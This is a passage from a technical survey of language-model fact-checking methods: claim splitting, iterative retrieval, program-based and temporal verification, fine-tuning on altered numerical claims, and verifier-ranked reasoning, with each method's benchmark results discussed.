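*SUCEA* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines splitting with a second search and needs no extra training. A language model splits the claim and replaces pronouns and vague phrases so that each part makes sense alone. The system searches Wikipedia for each part, rewrites the part using what it found, and searches again. The model then judges the whole original claim against the best passages, so it can still check how the parts relate.

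One claim is that the novel *Sons and Lovers* was its author's third. The claim doesn't name the author, but the first search finds a passage identifying him as D. H. Lawrence. The second search includes his name and finds a passage describing the book as his third published novel.

SUCEA tests its system on 200 claims from FoolMeTwice, a dataset from a game in which players write claims to fool one another. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy rose from 67.5% with a single search to 75.0% with the system, or 15 more correct verdicts. With Llama 3.1 70B, it rose from 65.5% to 73.5%. Four other methods that split claims but don't rewrite them gained 0 to 5 points.

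Rewriting the parts of a claim helped only when the model used the passages it had found. With a word-matching search and GPT-4o-mini, the system found at least one right passage for 33.5% of claims when it rewrote the parts this way, 26.0% without rewriting, and 25.0% when it rewrote them without seeing any passages. Leaving out the splitting step lowered the result by only 1 point with GPT-4o-mini, but by 7 points with Llama.

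FoolMeTwice claims need an average of only 1.29 pieces of evidence, so most of them aren't multi-hop. On WiCE, whose claims need 3.94 pieces on average, accuracy with GPT-4o-mini rose from 33.7% to 39.0%. However, 215 of the 358 WiCE claims have the label "partially supported", so a program that always gave that answer would score 60%. The WiCE result is therefore weak evidence that the method can verify long claims.

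In a sample of 50 failures, the team found that the model sometimes split claims too finely, leaving parts with too little information to search for. The instructions may encourage this, since their example of a good split puts "heavyweight" in one part and "title" in the next. In other failures, the model added facts from memory that misdirected the search.

### Questions that fact-checkers would ask

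Splitting should be especially useful for claims that compare quantities. *QuanTemp* (2024), a test set of real claims about numbers, reports that these were among the hardest and that splitting raised macro-F1 on them by 31.6%. Some errors remained because the model split a claim too far or not at all.

In *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, V, Prabhu and Anand (2025) introduce QuanTemp++, a follow-up dataset of about 15,000 claims that shows what better questions could achieve. They gave GPT-3.5 each claim with a professional fact-checker's published explanation and asked for the searches needed to check the claim.

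One claim was that the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, broke election rules by addressing a rally in Howrah on 6 April 2021. The queries cover where and when Howrah voted and the "silence period" before an election, which the claim doesn't mention but the verdict depends on. The area voted on 10 April and the silence period lasts 48 hours, so he didn't break the rule.

V and colleagues compared these queries with searching for the claim itself and with three ways of generating queries from the claim alone. They then trained an older language model, RoBERTa, to give verdicts from the results:

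| Source of the search queries | Evidence found in first 100 results (%) | Label accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim itself | 51 | 66.53 | 55.28 |
| ProgramFC, splitting the claim | 52 | 65.67 | 56.57 |
| ClaimDecomp, splitting the claim | 57 | 64.57 | 56.51 |
| Small model trained on the fact-checkers' queries | 56 | 66.25 | 57.28 |
| Fact-checkers' explanations | 82 | 66.45 | 58.92 |

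Splitting the claim without other information barely improved the search. The queries from fact-checkers' explanations did much better, but a system checking a new claim has no such explanation. The 82% also overstates how well these queries work, because V and colleagues used them to collect the evidence that counts as relevant.

Even with those queries, label accuracy stayed the same. Macro-F1 rose because the verifier got better at recognising claims with conflicting evidence, though it got worse at recognising true ones. V and colleagues attribute the small gain to verifiers handling ranges, thresholds and other numbers poorly. A stronger language model might make better use of the evidence. They recommend alternating between splitting and searching, so that each result can inform the next question, as the Nerva claim requires.

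### Checking each step before the next

When a system searches in rounds, a wrong early answer can still misdirect everything after it. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) addresses this with a second model that checks each step of reasoning as the first model writes it.

Each step must state one relation between two things, such as "Nerva is located in Huelva". The checking model is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 that Kwon and colleagues trained on about 11,500 examples, many with deliberately inserted errors. It compares the step with the supplied passages. If the passages don't support the step, it explains the problem and how to fix it, and the first model tries again, up to three times.

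Kwon and colleagues tested SAFE on 3,000 multi-hop questions, not claims. Each question came with ten passages, including all those needed to answer it. SAFE raised average accuracy across five open-weight models from 76.7% to 85.6%. The gain was 11.7 points on MuSiQue, the hardest of the three question sets. When the models checked their own steps instead, average accuracy fell to 75.2%, so a separate checker seems to matter.

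Stronger models gained less. On 300 questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 85.0% to 88.0% and GPT-5.4 mini from 86.7% to 90.0%. On the MuSiQue questions, GPT-5.4 mini scored slightly lower with the checker (80%) than without it (82%).

Another experiment, by Kwon and colleagues, is closer to the missing-page problem. They removed one needed passage from each question and trained the checker to write a search query when it detected a gap. Three open-weight models averaged 44.9% without the search and 85.8% with it.

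These tests favour SAFE somewhat, because Kwon and colleagues dropped questions for which their program couldn't find a fully supported chain of steps. That removed 14% of the MuSiQue validation questions.

SAFE also wouldn't catch every error in the Nerva example. It should reject a false statement about which province contains the town. But the passages support "Nerva is located in Spain", so the checker would probably accept it, although it doesn't help verify the claim. No passage states that Huelva is smaller than Madhya Pradesh, so a strict checker might also reject the comparison that settles the claim.

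### When splitting makes verdicts worse

Earlier studies disagreed about whether splitting helps. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports a test in which a model divided each claim into two to four facts, checked each against the same document and accepted the claim only if the document supported them all. GPT-4's results hardly changed, smaller checkers had mixed results, and the method cost two to four times as much.

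Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, attribute the disagreement to how the verifier is given evidence. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and people marked the evidence for each. Splitting improved a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's verdicts on the rumours when each small claim came with its own evidence. When the model received all the evidence again after every small claim, splitting didn't help and often made the verdicts worse. The same happened with claims from two other datasets.

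The *MiniCheck* test repeated the whole document in much the same way, which may be why it found so little benefit. But matching evidence to each part automatically is hard. In the study by Akhter and colleagues, people matched the evidence, and the system did not have to search for pages.

Poor splitting may be a smaller problem for ordinary text. *VetScore* (2026) manually checked 120 passages from answers to veterinary questions and found problems in 11 of the splits. Five of these slightly changed the meaning, and correcting the faulty splits made little difference to the scores. Splitting errors matter more for the attack claims, because a small change can remove the comparison or the order of events that makes them false.

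Leaving a claim whole can be as harmful as splitting it badly. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes errors in which a model trained to split claims left a complex statement whole, and the verifier accepted it on partial evidence. A verifier makes the same kind of error when it accepts a claim after checking only its most prominent part.

A model will get some of the verdicts on the parts wrong. Akhter and colleagues found that leaving a doubtful part unverified harms the final verdict less than answering it wrongly. In the Nerva example, a system that can't find the area of Huelva and leaves question 2 open would end with "not enough information". That verdict is wrong, but a system that uses the area of Spain instead could endorse a false claim.

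## Handing dates, sizes and sets to rules and code

Once a system has the areas of Huelva and Madhya Pradesh, an ordinary program can tell which is smaller without error. It can compare dates or count the rows of a table just as reliably. Many researchers therefore use a language model to extract the quantities and the relation between them from the text, and a program to do the comparing or counting.

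### A rule for "3 years after 2009"

Columbia's repaired system has a simple version of this. Hidey and colleagues illustrate it with the claim that the Latvian Soviet Socialist Republic was part of the Soviet Union "3 years after 2009". The system checks it in four steps:

1. A program breaks the claim and the evidence sentences into verbs and the phrases attached to them, and keeps only the phrases with dates.
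2. If several evidence sentences have dates, the system uses the one that its pointer network ranked highest.
3. A rule adds 3 to 2009 and gets 2012.
4. The rule compares 2012 with the date in the evidence, 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved. The verdict is "refuted".

If a claim gives a date range, the system checks whether the date in the evidence falls inside it. If a claim uses "before", "after" or "in" with a single date, the system compares that date with the one in the evidence.

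But two different dates don't always contradict each other. Latvia belonged to the Soviet Union for decades before 1991, so a claim that it was a Soviet republic "3 years after 1980" would be true. A rule that requires the computed year, 1983, to match 1991 would refute it. Hidey and colleagues don't explain how their rules treat conditions that last for years.

On 142 claims about a single event with a reworded date, the repaired system's FEVER score was 42.25%, compared with 27.46% for the original system. These percentages match 60 and 39 successes, a difference of 21. The two systems differ in other ways too, but the date rules probably explain most of the gain, because when Hidey and colleagues removed only those rules, the repaired system lost 17 successes across all 1,174 claims in the fix-phase data.

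The score on multi-hop temporal claims stayed at 0.0%. These claims often contain no date that the rules can use, but the 2025 survey by Liu and colleagues also lists the repaired system as a defence against them.

### Programs written for each claim

Fixed rules work only for the phrasings their writers anticipated. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*, instead had a language model write a new program for each claim. Their system, ProgramFC, turned claims about ordinary text into executable programs, as researchers had already done with claims about tables.

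The program writer was Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, which saw 20 examples of claims with their programs. For the claim that James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were both born in Canada, the program has four steps:

1. Verify that James Cameron was born in Canada.
2. Ask who directed *Interstellar*.
3. Verify that this person was born in Canada.
4. Return "true" if steps 1 and 3 are both true.

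The system puts the answer to step 2, Christopher Nolan, into step 3 before searching again, which gives the search a name that the claim leaves out. On HoVer claims that need four pages, searching this way improved the share of needed passages in the first ten results by 37.1%.

When given the evidence, ProgramFC scored a macro-F1 of 66.75 on four-page claims, compared with 58.08 when the same language model, Google's FLAN-T5, judged the whole claim at once. The gain was only about 2 points on four-page claims when the systems had to search for evidence, and about the same on two-page claims with the evidence supplied. ProgramFC took four to five times as long to run.

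Only step 4 is ordinary code. FLAN-T5 carries out the others, including any comparison. To check Pan and colleagues' example, "Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop", a program would look up when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, then ask FLAN-T5 whether one date is before the other. Codex struggled to write such programs because the claim mentions neither date. The Nerva claim poses the same problem, since nothing in it suggests a province.

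Pan and colleagues also had people examine 300 claims that ProgramFC got wrong. All the programs ran, but many did not represent the claim correctly. On two-page claims, 71% of the errors came from correct programs in which FLAN-T5 gave a wrong answer. On four-page claims, 77% came from faulty programs, usually because Codex had connected the parts of the claim incorrectly.

Newer systems give more of the work to code. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 121 works on formal methods in fact-checking and related fields. A 2025 system builds programs from ready-made functions that look up facts in a knowledge graph, a database of linked people, places and things. A 2026 project added comparison and counting to the logical formulas used with such graphs. It pairs 43,821 claims with formulas and includes a program that evaluates the formulas.

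Another 2026 system, VeriFin, checks financial claims against companies' filed data using a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold. According to Kekatos and colleagues, VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. That is strong evidence that VeriFin rarely accepts a false claim, but a checker that rejected everything would also accept none, and the review doesn't give the share of correct claims that VeriFin accepted.

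### The Nerva and Harrison claims as programs

A program for the Nerva claim could look like this:

```
# Claim: Nerva, Spain, is larger than Madhya Pradesh

limit = find_area("Madhya Pradesh")              # 308,252 km²
verdict = "not enough information"

for region in find_regions_containing("Nerva"):  # Huelva, Andalusia, Spain
    if find_area(region) < limit:                # Huelva: 10,148 km²
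        verdict = "refuted"
```

The functions whose names begin with "find" rely on a search and a language model, while the loop and the comparison are ordinary code. The program tries every region that contains Nerva, so it doesn't fail just because it looks up Spain first. If it finds only Spain, the verdict stays "not enough information", which is correct for that evidence. The program never returns "supported", because the size of a containing region can show that a town is smaller than another place but not that it is larger.

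The Harrison claim needs two dates:

```
# Claim: Indiana Territory's first governor
#        lived long enough to see it become a state

governor  = find_person("first governor of the Indiana Territory")
statehood = find_year("Indiana became a state")    # 1816
death     = find_year(governor + " died")          # 1841

if statehood or death is missing:  verdict = "not enough information"
elif death > statehood:            verdict = "supported"
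elif death < statehood:            verdict = "refuted"
else:                              compare the exact days
```

Both dates come from the evidence, so this program works on a claim that Columbia's date rules couldn't handle. A similar program would compare Bobby Orr's year of birth with the year the Canada Cup was first held. The hard part is now writing the condition `death > statehood`, because the model has to understand what "lived long enough to see" means.

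### Linking dates to events

A claim may contain several events, each with its own date. *Evidence-Based Temporal Fact Verification* (Barik, Hsu and Lee, 2024) introduced TACV, which keeps each date with its event. One example in the paper is the claim that Henry Condell published his First Folio in 1623 and performed several plays in 1620. TACV separates the two events and looks for evidence on each. Evidence that Condell ended his stage career in 1619 refutes the part about the plays, and therefore the whole claim.

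To find such sentences, TACV's ranking model uses both the meaning of the words and the gap between the dates in the claim and the evidence. A language model then gives a verdict on each event, and fixed rules combine the verdicts, as with the labels of Columbia's conjunctions.

This helps when the sentence needed to judge a claim shares few words with it. One false claim was that the manga artist Osamu Tezuka practised drawing as a young child in 2000. TACV found a sentence that gave his year of death, 1989. A rival system found sentences about his childhood drawing and his best-known manga series, none of which included a date, and labelled the claim "not enough information".

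The team tested TACV on two sets of dated claims, T-FEVER and T-FEVEROUS, which combine claims from FEVER and FEVEROUS with versions whose dates were altered. FEVEROUS is a dataset whose evidence includes Wikipedia tables. On T-FEVER, TACV's label accuracy was 52.15%, compared with 44.38% for the best of three other methods and 42.31% for always answering "refuted". On T-FEVEROUS it was 54.01%, compared with 48.69% for always answering "supported". TACV's FEVER score on T-FEVEROUS was only 15.38%, so most of its correct labels came without the full annotated evidence. Replacing its language model with GPT-4 Turbo raised label accuracy by about 3 points on each set.

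Altering dates automatically also produced some wrong labels. In one example, the claim was that the model Ashley Graham was on a magazine cover in 2018, and the evidence was that she was on the covers of two editions of *Vogue* in 2017. The claim's label was "refuted", although she could have appeared on covers in both years. People checked samples of 300 claims from each set and judged 97% and 98% of the labels correct.

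### Comparing the order of events

TACV checks each event separately, so it can miss that a claim puts events in the wrong order. For example, it accepted a claim that the Israeli academic Yossi Yona began a PhD and became a professor before joining a political party. All three events happened, but he joined the party while still at university.

Barik, Hsu and Lee (2024) developed ChronoFact to address this problem, and it rejected the claim. The system extracts events from the claim and the evidence, and a GPT model puts each set in chronological order. One trained network then judges whether the evidence supports each event in the claim, and another judges whether the two orders agree.

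Barik and colleagues also built a logical rule into the training. Let sᵢ and rᵢ be the probabilities that the evidence supports or refutes event i, and let s₀ and r₀ be the same for the order of events. Then the rule gives:

P(supported) = min(s₀, s₁, …, sₙ)

P(refuted) = max(r₀, r₁, …, rₙ)

Any remaining probability goes to "not enough information". If every event in the Yona claim had a 95% chance of support but the order had only a 5% chance, the whole claim would also have only a 5% chance. Training penalises ChronoFact for departing from this rule, but another trained network produces the final verdict, which can still break the rule.

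The team also created ChronoClaims, a set of about 47,500 claims with three to five events each. They took dated facts about a person or thing from the Wikidata database and had a GPT model turn them into a story. To make false claims, they shuffled the events. The table shows macro-F1 on this set, the two TACV sets and T-QuanTemp, a selection of real claims from QuanTemp that involve time.

| Dataset | GPT-4o | TACV | ChronoFact |
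|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoClaims | 61.93 | 63.42 | 85.49 |
| T-FEVER | 53.77 | 49.86 | 56.29 |
| T-FEVEROUS | 43.54 | 39.84 | 47.78 |
| T-QuanTemp | 53.12 | 49.69 | 65.67 |

ChronoFact had the best score on every set, but its 22-point lead over TACV on ChronoClaims overstates the benefit of comparing event orders. ChronoFact still scored 76.88 without the network that compares them, so the comparison accounts for about 9 of the 22 points. Much of the rest may come from training on 40,249 claims made the same way as the test claims. GPT-4o had no training examples, and newer models are much better at ordering a few dated events.

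Barik and colleagues examined 50 of ChronoFact's errors on ChronoClaims and found that 82% involved claims with no explicit dates, only words such as "thereafter". The Harrison claim is also of this kind.

Language models detect most changes when asked to compare the order of events directly. Eirew and colleagues used one to judge whether disaster reports matched a sequence of events. When they altered one event in a sequence, the model reversed its verdict in 86% of cases.

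### Running "all", "most" and "no" as code

A program can check a claim about a set once the set is in a table. *Evergreen* (2026) describes a system that writes such claims in the form

∃≥k t ∈ R : φ(t)

which means that at least k rows of the table R meet the condition φ. "Some" is the case where k is 1, and "all" is the case where k is the number of rows. For a claim about a proportion, the system multiplies the proportion by the number of rows. The condition can be one that code tests, such as whether an age is above 21, or one that needs a language model, such as whether a restaurant review mentions vegan options.

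Eida and colleagues tested how well language models write this kind of check. Four models wrote statements about 15-row tables, and each model then wrote a Python function to test each of its own statements. The models saw the column names but not the values, so they couldn't tailor the code to the data. One statement was that most patients over 60 had cholesterol above 200. The program found that three of the six patients over 60 did, and it returned "false" because "most" requires more than half.

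People then judged the statements for 30 tables per model, 2,400 in all. The programs agreed with them 91.2% of the time. Agreement was 97.5% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 79.7% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, whose code made some basic mistakes:

- It rejected the statement that most employees had a performance rating of at least 4.0 because one employee had 3.8. It had treated "most" as "all".
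- To check whether any corn farm used less than 645 kg of fertiliser, it found one that used 611 kg, reported that farm as a violation and returned "false".
- It found no exceptions to the statement that everyone with hypertension was over 40, but still returned "false".
- It marked all 15 basketball players as exceptions to the statement that every player was a guard, centre or forward, although each of them was one of the three.

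Python counted correctly in these cases. The errors were in what the code tested or in how it turned the result into a verdict.

Of the 211 disagreements, 172 were true statements that the programs rejected and 39 were false statements that they accepted. Most of the statements were true, so the programs had more chances to reject a true one. They rejected about 9% of the true statements and accepted about 8% of the false ones. These similar rates give little support to Eida and colleagues' conclusion that the programs err on the side of caution. Each model also checked its own statements, so a model that misunderstood "most" could have made the same mistake when writing a statement and when checking it.

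### What code cannot repair

A program can't supply evidence that the search missed. At best, it can return "not enough information", as the two programs above do. ProgramFC's programs can only return "true" or "false", so they give a verdict even when the search has found nothing useful.

Code also can't detect when the model has extracted the wrong fact. If it is given Harrison's year of birth instead of his year of death, the program compares the two years correctly but refutes a true claim. Kekatos and colleagues make a similar point about solvers, which prove something about a formula and not about the sentence it came from. If the model mistranslates the sentence, the solver's proof is valid but proves the wrong thing, and people may trust it more than an ordinary prediction. The review found no study of how often this happens in fact-checking.

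Sometimes a claim's wording doesn't make clear which formula is right. Kekatos and colleagues use the example "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025." A drop in the rate from 5.0% to 4.5% is a fall of 10%, but some readers would take the claim to mean ten percentage points. The result can also depend on whether the figures are seasonally adjusted and which revision of the data the checker uses. "Lived long enough to see" is ambiguous too, though less so. A claim can pass every logical test and still mislead readers by what it implies.

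Counting fails when the list is incomplete, for example when a table of moonwalkers lacks Harrison Schmitt. A separately recorded total could expose the gap. *CounQER* (Ghosh, Razniewski and Weikum, 2020) describes a system that matches totals with lists in databases such as Wikidata, for example the number of a person's children with the list of their names. If the number is four and the list has three names, a checker could be set not to rely on the list. Equal numbers are weaker evidence that the list is complete, because both records may be out of date. Many sets have no recorded total, so a program can't use this check to detect missing members.

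## Training on altered claims and choosing among several verdicts

Many fact-checking systems leave the whole verdict to a language model, which, unlike a program, can mistake six percent for 3.5%. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty give the example of a true claim that unemployment in the United States fell to 3.5% in February 2020. When they changed the figure to "six percent", a model with the correct figure in its evidence still called the claim true.

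One remedy is to train the model on claims with altered numbers. Another is to have a model check the same claim several times and then choose among its verdicts.

### Six changes to a number

The claims come from QuanTemp, a collection of more than 15,000 real claims about quantities and dates from 45 fact-checking organisations. Aarnes and Setty reduced its labels to "true" and "false". They gave each model the evidence directly, typically about 535 words of article text without the verdict summary, so a failed search could not cause errors.

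A program found the numbers in each claim and changed them in one of six ways:

- writing digits as words, so that "3.5%" becomes "three point five percent" or, with the wrong value, "thirty-five percent"
- adding "about", as in "about 50 years" or, with the wrong value, "about 5 years"
- giving a range, so that "30 million" becomes "25–35 million" or, with the wrong value, "10–15 million"
- putting in a random number of the same length
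- reversing the sign, so that "5%" becomes "-5%"
- blanking out the number with # symbols

A label-flipping change is an edit that changes a claim's correct verdict, here from true to false. The test set has 1,029 claims altered this way, made from 264 true ones.

The team then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which means that they continued the models' training on this particular task. Their method, QLoRA, leaves the original weights alone. For each large table of weights W, it trains two much smaller tables, B and A, and adds their product:

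W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and 32 columns, and A has 32 rows and k columns. B starts as all zeros, so the model is unchanged until training begins. Half of the training examples were original claims and half were altered. For comparison, the team trained another 8-billion-parameter model on original claims only.

The first row of the table shows how often models accepted the original true claims. The other rows show how often they correctly rejected claims after a change that flipped the label.

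| Change | GPT-5.4 Pro (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned (%) | Qwen3-8B, original claims only (%) | Qwen3-8B, altered claims too (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (claim accepted) | 78.12 | 74.71 | 86.35 | 95.83 | 93.18 |
| Digits or words | 86.06 | 86.05 | 69.59 | 7.41 | 96.30 |
| "About" | 92.70 | 91.97 | 85.05 | 8.63 | 95.68 |
| Range | 93.44 | 92.43 | 82.35 | 9.47 | 95.79 |
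| Random number | 90.14 | 92.06 | 86.98 | 12.50 | 99.54 |
| Sign reversed | 39.22 | 53.85 | 27.27 | 7.69 | 98.08 |
| Blanked out | 17.00 | 19.62 | 8.87 | 5.56 | 100.00 |
| All changes | 73.96 | 73.91 | 62.80 | 8.65 | 97.67 |

The model trained only on original claims accepted nearly all of the true ones, but it also accepted more than 90% of the claims made false by changing a number. Aarnes and Setty conclude that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to confirm a claim's wording instead of checking the claim. The model may also have learned to tell from the article whether the fact-checker agreed with the claim, and the article stays the same when the number changes.

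The two commercial models rejected more than a fifth of the original true claims, so some of their success on altered claims may come from a tendency to answer "false". The percentages also leave out answers in the wrong format, which made up 14.38% of Gemini's answers on the altered claims and 3% of GPT-5.4 Pro's. Stronger models have since come out.

Training on some kinds of altered claims protected the 8-billion-parameter model against some others, but not all. A version trained without claims that had "about" added still rejected 97.84% of the false claims of that kind. But a version trained without changes involving digits and words rejected only 62.04% of the claims altered that way, and one trained without reversed signs rejected only 67.31% of the claims with that change.

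### Is a claim with a blank in it false?

Claims with a blanked-out number or a reversed sign make up about a quarter of the altered claims. Based on the accuracy on each type, they account for nearly three-quarters of the errors made by GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and most of those errors are on the blanked-out numbers.

With its number blanked out, the unemployment claim would be that the rate fell to "####", and the evidence can't contradict a missing figure. The annotators of FEVER 2.0 would probably have rejected such a claim as ungrammatical. "Not enough information" would be a better label than "false", but in this test a model can only answer "true" or "false".

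There is still a case for rejecting these claims. HoVer uses the single label "not supported" for claims that are false or can't be checked, and a fact-checker shouldn't certify a statement with a blank in it. But a model has to get this rule from its instructions or its training. The version trained on every change except blanks rejected only 13.43% of the blanked claims, while a version trained on blanks alone rejected all of them.

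Without the blanked claims, GPT-5.4 Pro would score about 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash about 88% and the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model about 97%. The gap between the fine-tuned model and the commercial ones would shrink from 24 points to about 10. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 88.44% on all the altered claims, well ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, but without the blanked claims it would score about 85%, slightly behind.

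Claims with a reversed sign are a fairer test, because a claim that earnings were -5% contradicts evidence that they were 5%. Both commercial models did badly on these claims, but there were only 52, and a model might read the minus sign as a stray hyphen.

### Close is not the same as more than

Fine-tuning on altered claims also led the model to learn an unwanted behavior. Aarnes and Setty tested the model on VitaminC, a dataset that pairs a claim with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence, from before and after an edit. In the 5,227 pairs they used, the edit changes a number, so one version supports the claim and the other refutes it.

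The original 8-billion-parameter model got both versions right for 84.25% of the pairs. After fine-tuning on altered QuanTemp claims, that fell to 54.45%. In one error, it accepted that a film "grossed more than $25 million" on evidence of $24.9 million. It seems to have learned to check whether two numbers are about equal, which was enough for the altered claims it was trained on. A model that does this might accept that more than 13 people have walked on the Moon because the evidence says 12.

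Part of the loss may also arise because the fine-tuned model gives only a verdict, even when the instructions ask for reasoning, while the original model writes several hundred tokens of reasoning before it answers. Instructions that explained what "more than" requires raised the fine-tuned model's score to 69.16%.

Further training fixed the problem. A model trained on both datasets got 97.15% of the VitaminC pairs and 98.20% of the original and altered QuanTemp claims right. A model trained on VitaminC alone got only 80.86% right on QuanTemp, so training on one kind of comparison didn't carry over to the other.

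### Edits that should change nothing

A verifier can also fail by changing its verdict when a claim is edited without changing its meaning. Mamta and Cocarascu built FactEval to test for this. It includes a much wider set of edits than the QuanTemp study, and the two share only one, writing digits as words.

Some of FactEval's edits imitate ordinary mistakes, such as swapped letters, repeated words and verbs that don't agree with their subjects. Others are more deliberate, such as replacing letters with digits that look like them ("5candal is a M3xican band") or adding "and true is true" three times to the end of a claim. The edits don't change the evidence and shouldn't change the verdict.

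That assumption doesn't always hold. Replacing adjectives with synonyms turns the film *A Good Day to Die Hard* into "A nice Day to Die Hard", a film that doesn't exist. A model that then answered "not enough information" would count as fooled.

### Picking one of ten lines of reasoning

A model can reason its way to different verdicts on the same claim. *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that the money Kenyans abroad sent home reached a record of over 400 billion shillings in 2021. One passage of evidence matches the claim, and another gives the total as 3,718 million US dollars, which is about the same amount. The model mistook the two figures for a disagreement and answered "conflicting".

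In reasoning drift, a model starts out correctly but then misreads a detail and abandons the right answer. This occurred in about 34% of a sample of 100 QuanTemp claims.

Their remedy has three steps:

1. A language model checks the claim ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words, so that it produces different lines of reasoning.
2. A second, smaller model, the verifier, gives each line of reasoning a score.
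3. The system returns the verdict of the line with the highest score.

The verifier was trained on a model's reasoning about QuanTemp's training claims. Each line of reasoning got a 1 if its verdict matched the fact-checkers' label and a 0 if it didn't, so the verifier learned which reasoning tends to come with correct verdicts. Bad reasoning that happened to end in the right verdict also got a 1.

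A majority vote is a simpler alternative to using a verifier. In one example, nine of the ten lines of reasoning reached the wrong verdict, "conflicting", on a claim about the 1956 Republican Party platform. A vote would have failed, but the verifier picked the tenth, which was correct.

The table shows macro-F1 on QuanTemp, where the possible verdicts are "true", "false" and "conflicting". In every row, the system searched for its own evidence.

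| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 44.8 | 47.27 |
| Majority vote of ten | 46.2 | 45.07 |
| Verifier picks from ten | 53.2 | 49.21 |
| Verifier, for complex claims only | 53.91 | 51.00 |
| Perfect pick from ten | 72.9 | 65.97 |

Chungkham and colleagues report a relative gain of 18.8% over a single answer, which matches Llama's rise of 8.4 points, from 44.8 to 53.2. GPT-4o-mini's best result is 3.7 points above a single answer. Both models are old, and newer ones that reason at length before answering may benefit less.

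The version for complex claims uses the model's internal state to estimate whether a claim needs to be broken into sub-questions, and samples ten lines of reasoning only if it does. It was 1.8 times as fast as sampling for every claim. Actually breaking the claims into sub-questions lowered Llama's score with the verifier from 53.23 to 51.77, because some questions drew attention to side issues.

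The last row shows what a verifier that never missed a correct verdict would score. It is not a realistic target. Someone who guessed at random among three labels ten times would include the right one 98% of the time:

1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98

A perfect picker would then score very well even if no reasoning had produced the verdicts. The models' own scores in that row are far lower, which suggests that the ten lines of reasoning often reach the same wrong verdict.

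### The CheckThat! contests

CheckThat! is a yearly contest for fact-checking systems. One of its 2025 tasks was to verify claims with quantities or dates in English, Spanish and Arabic (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims*). The English claims came from QuanTemp.

A model's score on claims from the same set as its training data can be misleading. Anik, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 90% of the claims and tested it on the other 10%. They report a macro-F1 of 0.945, although their scores for the three labels average 0.88. On the contest's test claims, the model scored 0.42, compared with 0.40 or 0.41 without fine-tuning.

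The model got the high score only when it read whole documents. With three selected sentences per claim, it scored at most 0.66 on the claims held back for testing. The documents may have contained clues to the verdict that were missing from the contest's test set. Anik and colleagues suggest that the model learned patterns peculiar to their data or couldn't adapt to a different style of evidence.

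The 2026 task turned the method of Chungkham and colleagues into a competition. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026), in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, set out the rules. For each training claim, contestants received 20 lines of reasoning written by GPT-4o-mini. They had to train a verifier that ranks such lines and derives a verdict from the best ones. The final score combines macro-F1 with a measure of the ranking:

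Recall@5 = lines with the right verdict among the top five ÷ all lines with the right verdict

This measure can understate how good a ranking is. If all 20 lines have the right verdict, even a perfect ranking scores only 25%, because the top five contain five of the 20.

Sinha and Shrestha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, tried two verifiers on the English claims:

| Verifier | Macro-F1 | Recall@5 | F1 on "conflicting" |
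|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math | 58.98 | 24.77 | 12.74 |
| The same, with claims split into parts | 55.79 | 23.57 | 13.33 |
| Simple model based on word counts and shared numbers | 58.78 | 22.21 | 18.02 |

The simple model was almost as good as the language model at giving the final verdict. A likely reason is that the language model learned little about reasoning. Sinha and Shrestha describe its input as the claim and the verdict of each line, so it may have ranked the verdicts without seeing the reasoning or the evidence. BERT similarly predicted FEVER labels from the claims alone.

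Both verifiers did badly on "conflicting" claims. The Arabic test set had no such claims, and a model trained on Arabic text reached a macro-F1 of 84.85 on it. This score is not comparable with the English one, because choosing between two labels is easier than choosing among three.

### Five readings or a larger model

Using a larger model did not improve accuracy when Pavlíček and colleagues gave every system the same evidence for their 300 real claims. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model labelled 186 claims correctly, and the 27-billion-parameter one labelled 156. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, got 157 right, and Nvidia's Nemotron, with 30 billion, got 99.

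Asking the 9-billion-parameter model five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict raised its total to 196. Ties counted as "not enough information". The gain is 3.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.7).

Voting would help more if the errors were independent. The model was right 62% of the time. If each of five readings had that chance of being right, independently of the others, at least three would be right with probability

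10 × 0.62³ × 0.38² + 5 × 0.62⁴ × 0.38 + 0.62⁵ ≈ 0.72

That would mean about 215 correct verdicts. The model fell well short because it tended to make the same mistakes each time, and it gave the same verdict in all five readings on 200 of the claims. A vote corrects only the errors that depend on the order of the passages.

Each model's total can be split by whether it decided the claim or abstained, meaning that it answered "not enough information":

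right verdicts = right verdicts on decided claims + right answers of "not enough information"

This total is 153 + 33 = 186 for the 9-billion-parameter model and 118 + 38 = 156 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The larger model decided 146 claims and was right on 81% of them, while the smaller one decided 203 and was right on 75%.

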